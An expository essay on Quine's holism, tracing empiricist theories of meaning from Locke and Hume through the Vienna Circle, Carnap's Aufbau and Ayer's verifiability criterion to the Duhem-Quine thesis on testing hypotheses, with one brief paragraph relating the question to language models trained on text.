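# Quine's holism: whether language and theory are grounded in experience as a whole

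## The idea that meaning comes from experience

Quine's holism is the view that our statements about the world are tested against the evidence together, as one connected body, so we cannot divide the evidence among them and treat each statement's share as its meaning. Willard Van Orman Quine (1908–2000), an American logician and philosopher, set out this view in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), a paper aimed largely at philosophers from whom he had learned a great deal. He remained an empiricist himself, so his argument is easiest to understand in light of what earlier empiricists thought about meaning.

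### From words to sentences

Empiricism is the doctrine that knowledge of the world comes from the senses. John Locke, the English philosopher who gave it its classic form, supposed in *An Essay concerning Human Understanding* (1690) that the mind begins as "white paper, void of all characters", and that experience supplies all its contents. According to Locke, words get their meaning from experience indirectly, because a word stands for an idea in the mind of the person who uses it. A child who has noticed only the bright yellow of gold means that colour by "gold", and so calls the yellow in a peacock's tail gold as well. Someone who has also noticed the weight means a heavy yellow substance. Locke thought that people who have learned a word's sound without any idea to go with it speak as parrots do.

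The Scottish philosopher David Hume turned this into a test for empty terms. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, he called our vivid perceptions "impressions" and the fainter ones we have in thinking "ideas", and argued that every idea is a copy of some impression or a compound of such copies. We can imagine a golden mountain, for example, because we have seen gold and mountains. His evidence was that complex ideas, even the idea of God, always break down into simple ones copied from experience, and that people who lack a sense also lack its ideas, as a blind man has no notion of colours. He admitted that a person who had never seen one particular shade of blue could probably imagine it on seeing the gap in a graded series of blues, but he thought this exception too odd to overturn the rule. When a philosopher's word seems suspicious, Hume proposed asking "from what impression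 is that supposed idea derived?" If nobody can identify one, he took that to confirm the suspicion.

The test is too strict, though, if we apply it word by word. No impression seems to lie behind "nothing", for example. Locke saw this difficulty with negative words and answered that they signify the absence of an idea. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell gave a better answer in his 1905 paper *On Denoting*. He denied that "nothing" has any meaning by itself, and instead gave a meaning to each whole sentence in which it occurs. "Nothing is perfect" becomes "'x is perfect' is false, whatever x may be". The word "nothing" no longer appears, so there is no need to look for an experience to match it. Philosophers call this method definition in use, which means explaining an expression by showing how to rewrite the sentences that contain it.

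The German logician Gottlob Frege had already held, in *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884), that one should ask for the meaning of a word only in the context of a sentence. In 1951 Quine credited Russell with this change from words to sentences as the unit of meaning, but in the revised text of 1961 he credited Frege. The change suited empiricists because people check sentences against experience, such as "The kettle is hot", rather than single words such as "kettle".

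### The verification theory of meaning

The empiricists who developed this idea furthest were the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who met around the philosopher Moritz Schlick from 1924 to 1936 and whose outlook is called logical empiricism. The member most important to Quine's argument was the German philosopher Rudolf Carnap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vienna Circle* (2006), the group took a slogan from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who equated the sense of a proposition with the method of its verification in conversations with Schlick and his colleague Friedrich Waismann around the new year of 1930. The verification theory of meaning generalizes this slogan. It holds that the meaning of a statement is the way experience would confirm or disconfirm it, so two statements mean the same when the same experiences would count for and against both.

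The Vienna Circle wanted to use this idea to test whether sentences are meaningful, and so to argue against metaphysics. For example, if no possible observation would count for or against the claim that reality is ultimately spiritual, then on this view the claim is neither true nor false. Circle members accepted that such sentences might express a feeling or carry associations, and denied only that they state anything.

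If a statement's meaning is its method of verification, then a statement with no such method has no meaning. But someone could accept this test of meaningfulness without holding any view on what meaning is. The test was also hard to formulate. Requiring conclusive verification rules out most scientific laws, including "All copper conducts electricity", because no finite number of observations can prove them. By the mid-1930s, Carnap had given up on conclusive proof and asked only that a statement be partially testable.

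Logical empiricists also used the theory to account for logic and mathematics, and this second use matters more for Quine. These subjects had always been a problem for empiricists. If all knowledge comes from the senses, it is hard to explain why nobody runs experiments to find out whether three times five is half of thirty. Hume had replied by dividing the objects of reason into "relations of ideas", which thought alone can establish, and "matters of fact", whose contrary is always conceivable. For example, we trust that the sun will rise tomorrow, but supposing that it won't involves no contradiction.

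The modern version of Hume's division is the distinction between analytic and synthetic statements. An analytic statement is true by meaning alone. The stock example is "No bachelor is married", which anyone who knows what the words mean can see is true without surveying bachelors. A synthetic statement is true partly because of how the world is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* gives the example "Some bachelors are over six feet tall", which we can check only by observing bachelors.

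Carnap and his colleagues classed all of logic and mathematics as analytic. Soames (2012) reconstructs their reasoning in *The Place of Quine in Analytic Philosophy*. If we can know a truth without any evidence, it must place no constraint on the world, and a statement that places no constraint on the world can only be true because of its meaning. This fits the verification theory, which treats an analytic statement as the limiting case that experience confirms whatever happens. A married man, for example, is not a counterexample to "No bachelor is married", because he is not a bachelor. So empiricists could keep the certainty of mathematics without crediting the mind with any special insight into reality.

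### Quine and the two dogmas

Quine knew this programme at first hand. He studied mathematics at Oberlin College and completed a doctorate at Harvard in 1932 on *Principia Mathematica*, Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's work on the logical foundations of mathematics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, he spent the next year on a travelling fellowship in Vienna, Warsaw and Prague, where Carnap was teaching. He taught at Harvard from 1936 until retiring in 1978.

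In "Truth by Convention" (1936), Quine was already questioning the idea that logical truths are true because of conventions speakers have adopted. There are infinitely many logical truths, so speakers cannot have adopted a convention for each one. They would need a few general conventions, such as "All sentences of the form 'S or not S' are true", from which the rest follow. But it takes logic to get from that convention to the truth of "Los Angeles is in California or it isn't", because one has to reason that what holds of every sentence of that form holds of this one. Soames judges the critique powerful but adds that it changed few minds for years.

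*Two Dogmas of Empiricism* argues that two beliefs held by empiricists are ill founded. The first is that there is a fundamental divide between analytic truths, which rest on meanings, and synthetic truths, which rest on fact. The second is reductionism, the belief that each meaningful statement is equivalent to some logical construction out of terms that refer to immediate experience. Quine expected that abandoning these dogmas would blur the line between speculative metaphysics and natural science. He also expected a shift toward pragmatism, by which he meant judging a whole system of beliefs by how well it helps us deal with experience.

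In the first four sections of the paper, Quine looks for an explanation of "analytic" that does not take the notion for granted, and he does not find one. "No unmarried man is married" is a truth of logic, since it stays true whatever "man" and "married" mean, as long as "no" and "un-" keep their sense. "No bachelor is married" becomes a truth of logic only when we replace "bachelor" with its synonym "unmarried man", so we need an account of synonymy. Definition does not supply one, because a lexicographer who defines "bachelor" as "unmarried man" is reporting that people already use the two alike; only a newly invented abbreviation creates a synonym. In a language that consists only of predicates and logic, two expressions can differ in meaning even if we can swap them in any sentence without turning a truth into a falsehood. If every creature with a heart also has a kidney, "creature with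 a heart" and "creature with a kidney" pass this test. Adding "necessarily" to the language makes the test strict enough, since it is not necessary that whatever has a heart has a kidney. But "necessarily", in the sense the test requires, is true of all analytic statements and no others, so whoever relies on it has assumed the notion in question. Quine says the argument is not flatly circular but has the form of "a closed curve in space". Carnap could lay down rules that list the analytic statements of a language he had invented, but such a list shows only which statements have the label, not what the label means. Quine concludes that nobody has drawn a boundary between analytic and synthetic statements, and that the belief in one is "a metaphysical article of faith".

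How much this establishes depends on what one expects of an explanation. Many respectable notions are explained in terms of one another, and a reader who is content with "synonym" as it stands will not see the circle as a failure. Quine wanted an account in terms that a natural scientist could accept, without any prior appeal to meaning. He objected to treating meanings as items that explain things, but he did not think that words are meaningless.

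Quine also softened his position later. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he came to allow that a sentence is analytic for a speaker who learned that it is true while learning to use one or more of its words, and analytic without qualification if this holds for every native speaker. "Bachelors are unmarried" presumably passes, and so perhaps does elementary logic, but mathematics, which Carnap most needed to be analytic, does not. Quine called the notion useful but "epistemologically insignificant", because we may have to give up even a sentence that we learned along with its words, for the same sort of reason as any other. That is hard to believe of "Bachelors are unmarried", but easier to believe of "Force equals mass times acceleration", which a student may learn as a definition and a physicist may still have good grounds to give up.

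Quine acknowledges one way out of the circle. If the verification theory is correct, statements are synonymous when the same experiences confirm and disconfirm them. An analytic statement can then be defined as one synonymous with a truth of logic, which saves the analytic-synthetic distinction. Whether the first dogma survives therefore depends on the second, the claim that each statement has confirming experiences of its own.

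### Three candidate units of meaning

The question behind both dogmas is how large a piece of language must be to have its own content in experience. Locke and Hume thought a word was enough. Frege, Russell and the verification theorists thought it had to be a sentence, and Carnap took this view furthest by trying to construct the physical world from experience, statement by statement. Quine thought a sentence was still too small and that the unit had to be a body of theory. In 1951 he wrote that "the unit of empirical significance is the whole of science."

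If the word is the unit of meaning, then in "The water in this pan is at 90 degrees", the words "water", "pan" and "90" must each be traced to sensations, and it is not obvious which sensations "90" would be traced to. If the sentence is the unit, its words need no sensations of their own, because the whole sentence can be tested, for example by checking that a thermometer reads 90. Someone who takes the theory as the unit will reply, as the French physicist Pierre Duhem had argued about experiments in physics, that the reading is evidence about the water only for people who also believe a good deal about thermometers. Any experience that supports the sentence therefore also supports those beliefs about thermometers.

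On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading of Quine's mature view, a chunk of theory larger than a single sentence but smaller than all of science is usually enough to have consequences for experience. The whole of science is involved in principle, but perhaps never in practice. This is still a problem for the verification theory, because if single sentences are not tied to experiences of their own, their meanings cannot consist of such experiences.

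The same question now arises about language models. A language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values, that developers train to predict text. It estimates what comes next in a passage, and training adjusts the values to improve the estimates. Developers often go on to train it on human feedback, images and tasks, but it learns most of its words from other words. By Locke's standard, a model trained only on text uses words as a parrot does, because no idea copied from the senses lies behind its use of "gold". A verification theorist would ask which observations the model could check each sentence against. The answer is less clear on Quine's view, because he holds that most human sentences also connect with experience only through other sentences, and that the body of sentences as a whole must connect with the world.

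## Why statements cannot be translated into experience one by one

The verification theory of meaning requires every statement to have its own connection with experience, and Quine considers two accounts of that connection. On the strong account, which he calls radical reductionism, every statement can be translated into statements about immediate experience, so "There is a red book on the desk" is shorthand for a long statement about what someone sees and feels. On the weak account, no translation is required, but for each statement, some possible experiences would make it more likely to be true and others would make it less likely. Someone can accept the weak account and reject the strong one. For example, they might think that a glimpse of red supports the statement about the book without thinking that the statement is about glimpses.

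Quine argues in *Epistemology Naturalized* (1969) that translating statements about physical things into statements about sensations would clarify how science depends on the senses and show that we could manage without words for physical things. If every statement about tomatoes had an equivalent that mentioned only sensations, logic and set theory (the theory of collections, from which mathematicians can construct the rest of mathematics), anyone who accepted those would have no further reason to be suspicious of talk about tomatoes. Quine's Latin tag for this is *definire est eliminare*, "to define is to eliminate". The translation would not make science certain, because a generalization such as "All ripe tomatoes are red" would still cover unobserved cases.

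### Carnap's construction of 1928

Carnap came closest to carrying this out, in *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* (*The Logical Structure of the World*, 1928), usually called the *Aufbau*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he started from one person's stream of consciousness, divided into moments. He treated each moment as a single unit containing everything the person is conscious of at the time, because he took the Gestalt psychologists to have found that whole experiences come before separate sensations. The only relation he assumed between moments was that the person remembers one as similar in some respect to another.

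Carnap built up the rest by definition. Roughly, he defined a particular blue in the top left corner of the visual field as the class of all the moments that contain it, and he found such classes by considering only which moments resemble which. He then sorted these qualities into senses and identified sight as the only sense with five dimensions, two for a place in the visual field and three for the hue, saturation and brightness of a colour. Since each step is a definition, we could in principle rewrite a statement about colours in the visual field as a very long statement about remembered similarity. Later critics found faults in some of these definitions, but Quine admired them and objected instead to the next step.

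That step leads from private experience to physical things. Carnap represented each place at each moment by four numbers, x, y and z for the place and t for the time, and proposed to assign colours to these points so that the result fits what the person sees. He gave twelve rules for the assignment. Some connect it to the visual field. For example, a colour that appears in a certain direction must lie somewhere on a straight line from the eye in that direction. Others require colours to change as little as possible, move as slowly as possible and follow paths that bend as little as possible. Quine described the goal as "the laziest world compatible with our experience". We may also have to assign colours to points nobody is looking at.

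### A red spot at two distances

Suppose a person sees a red spot at three moments. The visual field gives the spot's direction but not its distance. Quine stressed in a later paper, which Lam (2018) quotes in *Why "is at"?*, that only considerations about the assignment as a whole can settle the distance. For simplicity, suppose that we know where the person is standing, and that the spot can move only east or west along a line somewhere to the north. Here are two rival assignments.

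| Moment | Person stands | Spot appears | If the line is 2 m north | If the line is 4 m north |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at the start | due north | spot is due north of the start | spot is due north of the start |
| 2 | 2 m east of the start | 45° west of north | spot has not moved | spot has moved 2 m west |
| 3 | 2 m east of the start | 56° west of north | spot has moved 1 m west | spot has moved another 2 m west |

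Both assignments fit all three experiences. After the first moment, nothing favours either distance. After the second, Carnap's rules favour the nearer line, because on that line the spot is at rest. So we accept "Red is two metres north of the start at moment 1". The third experience puts that statement in doubt. On the nearer line, the spot rests and then starts to move, so its path through space and time has a bend. On the farther line, the spot moves more, but at a steady speed, so its path is straight. Of all the distances the line could have, two metres gives the least movement and four metres gives the only straight path. The rule about slowness therefore favours the nearer line and the rule about straightness favours the farther one, and Carnap gave no exact way of weighing the two rules.

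Whether red is two metres north at the first moment thus depends on what the person sees later and on where we put the spot at the other moments, so no single experience makes the statement true. Lam thinks that having to revise the assignment as experience grows would do no harm by itself, because we might still reach an adequate translation in the end. The problem is the kind of conflict that arises at the third moment, where several assignments may satisfy the rules equally well but contradict one another.

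This is also why Quine says that Carnap never defined "is at". In "Red is at x, y, z, t", Carnap had already dealt with the colour, and the four numbers belong to mathematics, so only "is at" remains to be defined. Russell's method lets us replace any sentence containing "nothing" with an equivalent that lacks the word. Carnap's rules let us decide which sentences containing "is at" to accept, given the others we accept, but not rewrite them without it. In Quine's words, the rules "counsel us in its use but not in its elimination". He concluded that the book fell short of a reduction in principle as well as in detail. Carnap came to agree, and wrote in the preface to the second edition that he had gone beyond the limits of explicit definition without clearly realizing it.

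Quine called Carnap's rules a good, deliberately oversimplified picture of what scientists really do. He said his own proposal, that statements are tested against experience together, came essentially from this part of Carnap's book.

### Could a better construction succeed?

One failed construction does not show that every construction must fail, as Lam argues in detail. Quine showed that Carnap's rules are no substitute for definitions. To prove that the project fails in principle, he also needed to show that nobody could replace the rules with definitions, and his criticism of the *Aufbau* includes no argument for that. Carnap wrote in 1928 that his treatment of physical space was not fully satisfactory. He expected no difficulty in putting such constructions into logical form once their content was precisely known, so he may have meant the rules as a stopgap.

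The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a possible version of the missing definition, in which Carnap defines the assignment of colours as the one function that satisfies his rules. The American philosopher David Lewis later proposed this device for theoretical terms in general. In the example, "Red is two metres north of the start at moment 1" would become "The assignment that best satisfies the rules, given all my experiences, puts red two metres north of the start at moment 1", which no longer uses "is at". According to the same article, Hannes Leitgeb argued in 2011 that a project of this kind can overcome Quine's objection if it aims only to preserve the empirical content of statements.

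The definition works only if exactly one assignment is best, and after the third experience we would need an exact rule for trading slowness against straightness to guarantee that. The best assignment might also be wrong, as it would be if an elaborate illusion satisfied all the rules. Even if neither problem is fatal, the translation of every statement about physical things would mention all of the person's experiences. It would specify which complete histories of experience make the statement true, but it would not provide the pairing with particular experiences that a verification theorist might have hoped for.

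Quine doubts that statements can be translated into experience one by one because a typical statement about physical things has observable consequences only together with other statements. This general argument doesn't depend on the *Aufbau*. If it is right, separate translations are impossible. Otherwise, Carnap's failure to produce them is only weak evidence that they are impossible.

Another objection is that Quine misread the *Aufbau*. *Carnap's Aufbau Reconsidered* (Friedman, 1987) argues that Carnap mainly wanted to explain how science can be objective when each person starts from private experiences. Carnap's answer was that science describes only structure, the pattern of relations among things. He illustrated this with a railway map that has no names on it. By counting the lines that meet at each junction and the stations between junctions, we could usually work out which dot is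 which station. Friedman points out that most of Carnap's technical work stays within private experience, which would be odd if his main purpose had been to get from there to physical things. Carnap also said that one could equally well begin with the objects of physics and construct experience from them. Alan Richardson and others have developed this reading.

Friedman grants that the book contains an attempt to reduce everything to experience and that the attempt fails, so his reading changes our view of Carnap more than our view of reductionism. He also thinks the search for structure ran into a deeper problem. Carnap hoped to identify even his basic relation of remembered similarity by its structure alone, but reshuffling the moments of experience always produces another relation with the same structure. To exclude these other relations, Carnap had to restrict himself to relations that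 people can experience, which brought back the appeal to private experience he had wanted to remove.

### From definitions to reduction sentences

By the time of *Testability and Meaning* (1936), Carnap had given up on translating everything by definition, partly because he could not define ordinary words such as "soluble in water" in terms of what we can observe. The obvious definition is that a thing is soluble if, whenever it goes into water, it dissolves. But in the logic Carnap was using, "whenever A, B" is true if A never happens. A wooden match that burnt up completely yesterday without ever touching water would therefore count as soluble, which is absurd. In English we would say that a soluble thing *would* dissolve if it went into water, but Carnap's logic had no counterpart of "would", and it is hard to say what makes such a statement true of a match that no longer exists.

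So Carnap introduced the word with what he called a reduction sentence: if x goes into water at any time, then x is soluble if and only if x dissolves at that time. This settles the matter only for things that go into water, so we can call the match neither soluble nor insoluble. We can settle more cases by adding laws as we discover them. If two things made of the same substance are either both soluble or both insoluble, then the match was insoluble, because other pieces of wood have gone into water without dissolving. The question remains open for any substance of which no sample has ever touched water. We could decide to count all such things as soluble, or all as insoluble, but Carnap thought that scientists would want to do neither, since later experiments may show that some are soluble and others are not.

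Many scientific terms need several reduction sentences. Physicists can measure an electric current by the heat it produces in a conductor, by how far it deflects a magnetic needle, or by how much silver it separates out of a solution, and Carnap gives a reduction sentence for each method. He noticed that each sentence by itself is a convention about how to use the term and has no factual content, but that together they imply that a certain deflection of the needle goes with a certain quantity of silver, which could have turned out to be false. This fits Quine's later view rather well, because the factual content belongs to the group of sentences and not to any one of them.

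As Carnap himself said, a reduction sentence does not in general let us remove the new word from the sentences that contain it. Quine thought that this gave up the point of the project. A definition of "soluble" would have shown that we can do without the word, whereas a reduction sentence shows only one way people might have started to use it. To learn how people really get from experience to scientific language, Quine thought it more sensible to study psychology than to make up a history. His criticism is fair if the aim was to show that we can do without physical terms, but by 1936 Carnap's aim was more modest. He wanted to connect scientific terms with observation while leaving room for discoveries, and for that purpose an incomplete explanation of a term is better than a definition that scientists would later have to withdraw.

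David Chalmers proposes another replacement for definition in *Constructing the World* (2012), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names as the best-known recent work in the spirit of the *Aufbau*. He starts from the fact that we can often tell whether a word applies to a case without being able to define the word. Philosophers have tried for decades to define "knowledge" without agreeing, yet if we hear in enough detail what someone believes and why, we can usually say whether that person knows it. Chalmers therefore asks for a priori entailment instead, where "a priori" means without relying on evidence from the senses. He claims that an ideal reasoner who knew a limited stock of basic truths could work out all other truths by reasoning alone. On this approach, Carnap would not have needed to define "is at", as long as someone who knew all the basic truths could work out what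 is where.

But Chalmers's stock of basic truths is much richer than Carnap's. It includes the truths of physics, truths about conscious experience, the fact that this is all there is, and facts about who and when one is. So he has not shown that experience alone is enough, and an empiricist like the early Carnap would still have to construct the physical world. Chalmers also relies on the a priori, which Quine trusted no more than the analytic, because we might come to revise any piece of reasoning. Chalmers replies that we can distinguish changing one's mind from changing the meaning of one's words. If someone is confident that a statement would be true given certain evidence, but then receives exactly that evidence and denies the statement without any mistake in reasoning, Chalmers concludes that the person now means something different by it. This reply depends on people having definite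 expectations about such cases in advance. A follower of Quine can doubt that they do, especially for the surprising discoveries that lead scientists to give up old principles.

### Whether each statement has its own evidence

According to Lam, Quine said forty years later that radical reductionism had been "a straw man" in his paper, and that his real target was the weaker, moderate kind. Carnap's work of 1936 shows its appeal. From "There is a white sheet of paper on this table" we can derive any number of predictions about what we would see or measure, and as more of them come true we become more confident in the statement, though we can never verify it completely. Quine denies that these predictions are the statement's own evidence, as they naturally seem to be, because we can derive them only with the help of other beliefs, for instance about the lighting.

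In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), the British philosopher A. J. Ayer tried to state how a single statement must be related to observation to be meaningful. The lecture notes *Ayer on the criterion of verifiability* (2004) set out his attempts and the objections to them. Ayer could not require a meaningful statement to follow from observations, since statements about electrons, for example, do not. He required only that the statement, together with some other premises, entail an observation statement that does not follow from those premises alone. But he put no limit on the other premises, and the philosopher Isaiah Berlin saw that any statement could therefore pass the test. For example, "The Absolute is lazy", a parody of the metaphysics Ayer wanted to exclude, passes with the premise "If the Absolute is lazy, then this is red", because together they entail "This is red", which does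 not follow from the premise alone.

In the second edition, of 1946, Ayer restricted the premises. He called a statement directly verifiable if it is an observation statement, or if together with observation statements it entails a further observation statement that they do not entail alone. He called a statement indirectly verifiable if together with certain premises it entails a directly verifiable statement that those premises do not entail alone. Each premise must be analytic, directly verifiable, or a statement we can independently show to be indirectly verifiable. A statement that is not analytic has literal meaning only if it is directly or indirectly verifiable.

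The American logician Alonzo Church proved in his 1949 review *Alfred Jules Ayer, Language, Truth and Logic* that the revised criterion is no better. Let S be any statement, such as "The Absolute is lazy". Choose three observation statements, none of which entails another, such as "The kettle is hot", "The cup is blue" and "The bell is ringing". Let T be the compound statement "Either the kettle is not hot and the cup is blue, or the bell is ringing and S is false."

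1. T is directly verifiable. If we add "The kettle is hot" to T, we rule out the first half, so the second half must hold and the bell is ringing. "The bell is ringing" does not follow from "The kettle is hot" alone, so T meets Ayer's condition.
2. If we add S to T, we rule out the second half, so the first half must hold and the cup is blue. T is a permitted premise, because it is directly verifiable. So if "The cup is blue" does not follow from T alone, S is indirectly verifiable.
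3. Suppose that "The cup is blue" does follow from T alone. Then it follows from each half of T, including "The bell is ringing and S is false". It does not follow from "The bell is ringing" alone. So "S is false", together with an observation statement, entails a new observation statement, and the denial of S is directly verifiable.

So for any statement S, either S or its denial passes Ayer's test. Ayer could not count only one of them as meaningful, because the denial of a meaningless statement is also meaningless.

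Church's proof defeats one criterion, and someone may find a version without the loophole. But the problem doesn't come only from Ayer's wording. He had to allow other premises, because most scientific statements have no observable consequences without them. The consequences then followed from the combination, so he needed a way to tell whether S had contributed to them. Berlin and Church each found a combination in which S seems to contribute an observable consequence although it has nothing to do with what anyone observes.

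## Why no hypothesis is tested alone

Extra premises like the ones Ayer had to allow also play a part in ordinary experiments. Quine (1992) describes a typical case in *Pursuit of Truth*. Some mineralogists find an unfamiliar pinkish crystal, which they name litholite, and one of them guesses its chemical composition. Together with the chemistry the mineralogist already accepts, this guess implies that any piece of litholite will give off hydrogen sulfide when heated above 180°C. The mineralogist then heats a piece and sniffs for the gas.

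If there is no smell, the mineralogist will probably drop the guess. But the prediction also depended on the rest of the chemistry, on the thermometer and on the crystal really being litholite. Call the guess H, the auxiliary hypotheses A1 to An, and the predicted smell O. Then the reasoning is as follows:

1. H, A1, ..., An together imply O.
2. O is false.
3. Therefore at least one of H, A1, ..., An is false.

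Logic alone doesn't determine which statement is false. With two auxiliary hypotheses, for example, the three statements can be true or false in eight combinations, and the failed prediction rules out only the one in which all three are true. H, the hypothesis being tested, is still true in three of the remaining seven.

### Prediction and refutation

In *Quine's 'Needlessly Strong' Holism*, Verhaegh separates two claims within confirmation holism. According to the prediction thesis, only a cluster of statements, not a single hypothesis, implies an observable prediction. On the falsification thesis, a failed prediction refutes only the cluster, because logic cannot determine which of its members is false.

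The falsification thesis follows from the prediction thesis. If H does not imply O by itself, then H can be true while O is false, so the failure of O cannot refute H. According to Verhaegh, Quine regarded the prediction thesis as an empirical claim and supported it by pointing to how scientists work and how people learn scientific language. *Confirmation Holism and Underdetermination in Quine's Thought* (Severo 2012) gives the example "Most living plants produce oxygen in the presence of sunlight". Deriving an observation from this statement also requires saying how to recognize a living plant and how to detect oxygen.

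Severo mentions two exceptions. A sentence that already reports something observable implies itself, and a cluster of hypotheses joined with "and" makes one long sentence that has observable consequences. The long sentence doesn't help the verification theory, because it is a theory written as a single sentence.

Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, thinks there are more exceptions, even in physics. According to Kepler's first law, planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus. Gillies says that if we observe many positions of a planet and they do not lie on such an ellipse, we have refuted the law by itself. But astronomers need optics to work out a planet's position from what they see in a telescope, and they have to correct for the bending of light in the atmosphere. Whether Kepler's law is an exception therefore depends on whether we count the planet's position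 as observed or inferred.

### Uranus and Mercury

In the 1840s, the observed orbit of Uranus, then the most distant known planet, did not match the orbit that astronomers had calculated. Their calculation used Newton's three laws of motion and his law of gravitation, along with auxiliary hypotheses, including that only gravity acts on the planets, that the sun is much heavier than any of them, and that there are seven of them. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's laws and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth planet would have to be to disturb Uranus in the observed way, and in 1846 observers found Neptune less than a degree from the predicted position.

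Astronomers had a similar problem with Mercury. The point where its orbit comes closest to the sun, the perihelion, moves around the sun slowly, but slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. In 1898 Simon Newcomb put the excess at 41.24 seconds of arc per century, give or take 2.09, which is less than an eightieth of a degree. Le Verrier had tried the method that worked before and proposed a planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun, but nobody found it. In 1915 Albert Einstein replaced Newton's theory of gravity with general relativity, which gives an excess of 42.89 seconds, within Newcomb's margin.

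The failed predictions about Uranus and Mercury had the same logical form. Astronomers resolved the first by changing an auxiliary hypothesis and the second by changing the central theory, but the discrepancies alone did not show which to change. Blaming the auxiliary hypotheses first would have worked for Uranus but not for Mercury. The search for Vulcan did not strictly settle the matter either, since it relied on assumptions about how bright such a planet would be. Astronomers were right to blame the assumed number of planets for the Uranus discrepancy, but the discovery of Neptune did not show that Newton's theory was true, and the theory was in fact false.

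### Duhem on crucial experiments

Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, argued that physicists face this problem because of their instruments. A physiologist can cut one root of a spinal nerve and report which movements the animal loses, without mentioning any theory of nerves. A physicist cannot set physical theory aside in this way, because an instrument's reading means something only to a person who accepts the theories behind it.

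One of Duhem's examples is an experiment by Otto Wiener on polarized light, which vibrates in only one direction. F. E. Neumann had made an assumption about this direction. Wiener used it to predict that a beam of light and its reflection would produce a certain pattern of light and dark bands. The pattern did not appear, so Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that the intensity of light depends on the kinetic energy of the vibration. The mathematician Henri Poincaré pointed out that Neumann's assumption is compatible with Wiener's result if the intensity depends on potential energy instead.

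Duhem concluded that a crucial experiment, one that proves a hypothesis by refuting all its rivals, is impossible in physics. The idea of such an experiment goes back to Francis Bacon, who compared it to a signpost at a crossroads. Duhem's main example is Léon Foucault's measurement of the speed of light in water and in air. Newton held that light consists of tiny projectiles. His optics implies that when light passes from air into water, the refractive index (a measure of how much the light bends) equals its speed in water divided by its speed in air. The index is greater than one, so light should travel faster in water. According to the rival theory, light consists of waves and should travel more slowly in water, and Foucault found that it does. François Arago, who had proposed the experiment, thought that this result would show that light is a wave.

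One of Duhem's two objections was that Foucault tested all of Newton's optics at once. The mistake might lie in the idea that light consists of projectiles, or in Newton's assumptions about the forces water exerts on them. Duhem thought physicists could have built a theory of projectiles that agreed with Foucault's result if they had cared enough.

Duhem's other objection would apply even if everything else in Newton's optics were certain. In geometry, we can prove a statement by showing that its denial leads to an absurdity, because one of the two must be true. But "Light is a swarm of projectiles" and "Light is a vibration in a medium" could both be false. Duhem asked of light, "is it forbidden to be anything else at all?" James Clerk Maxwell had shown that light could be an electrical disturbance. Physicists now describe light as having both wave and particle properties, which Arago's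 choice between the two excluded.

Gillies suggests a weaker definition, on which an experiment is crucial if two theories predict opposite results, so that one of them must be rejected. This definition avoids Duhem's second objection because it doesn't require the surviving theory to be true. But the first objection still applies whenever the theories need auxiliary hypotheses to make their predictions.

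### Good sense

Duhem did not think physicists should keep a theory just because logic allows it. He imagined two physicists whose theory has made a false prediction. One keeps the basic hypotheses and adds corrections, while the other replaces one of the basic hypotheses. Neither is illogical, but we may still judge that the first is patching a failed theory or that the second is giving up a good one over a detail. Duhem called the ability to make such judgments "good sense". According to Ariew's *The Duhem Thesis* (1984), Duhem meant a faculty like intuition, outside logic but not outside reason.

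For example, the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot defended the projectile theory for years by adding corrections and further hypotheses, while Augustin Fresnel devised new experiments that favoured waves. Biot gave up after Foucault's result. Duhem says that logic did not compel him to, but that he would have lacked good sense if he had held out much longer. Duhem admitted that good sense is vague and that people may disagree for a long time about what it recommends. He also thought that vanity distorts it, so a physicist must be an impartial judge as well as a good mathematician.

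Gillies accepts that scientists need good sense but considers Duhem's account only the start of an explanation, since it doesn't say what good sense consists of or why some intelligent people lack it. Duhem himself is an example, since he rejected atomism, Maxwell's electrodynamics and relativity, all of which proved successful. His philosophy left room for Einstein's change to the law of gravity, which he had called provisional, yet in 1915 he attacked relativity in a wartime pamphlet against German science.

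### How Quine's thesis differs from Duhem's

Gillies and Ariew both argue that the common name "the Duhem-Quine thesis" hides important differences between Duhem's view and Quine's. Severo quotes Quine's later recollection that he had not known about Duhem when he wrote *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, and that he added a footnote about him in a reprint after two colleagues pointed out the connection. Quine could have met the idea in Carnap's *The Logical Syntax of Language*, which credits it to Duhem and Poincaré.

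Duhem argued that no hypothesis in physics can be tested alone. He noted that chemists and physiologists also rely on physical theories when they use instruments such as thermometers, but he thought they could otherwise compare theory and fact fairly simply. Quine extended the claim to all our beliefs, including logic and mathematics. In 1951 he also claimed that we test the whole of science at once, which he later called needlessly strong. Gillies thinks Duhem was right to limit the thesis but set the limit in the wrong place, because physics contains some laws we can test directly, such as the law of refraction for glass, and other sciences contain highly theoretical hypotheses that we cannot. Gillies also agrees with Quine that the thesis applies to mathematics and logic. Duhem thought common sense establishes the axioms of Euclid's geometry, but Einstein gave up Euclidean geometry to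 explain gravity.

Quine's thesis is also stronger than Duhem's. Ariew separates the claim that we cannot refute empirical statements one at a time from the claim that we can hold on to any statement by adjusting others, and finds at most the first in Duhem. Duhem says each of the two imagined physicists may be satisfied *if* their revision succeeds, but he does not promise that it will. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, likewise argues that the impossibility of conclusive refutation does not imply that we can always save a hypothesis. Ariew adds that Duhem's claim depends on facts about experiments in physics, so evidence could lead Duhem to limit it further. It is harder to say what would count as evidence against Quine's claim, which covers all statements.

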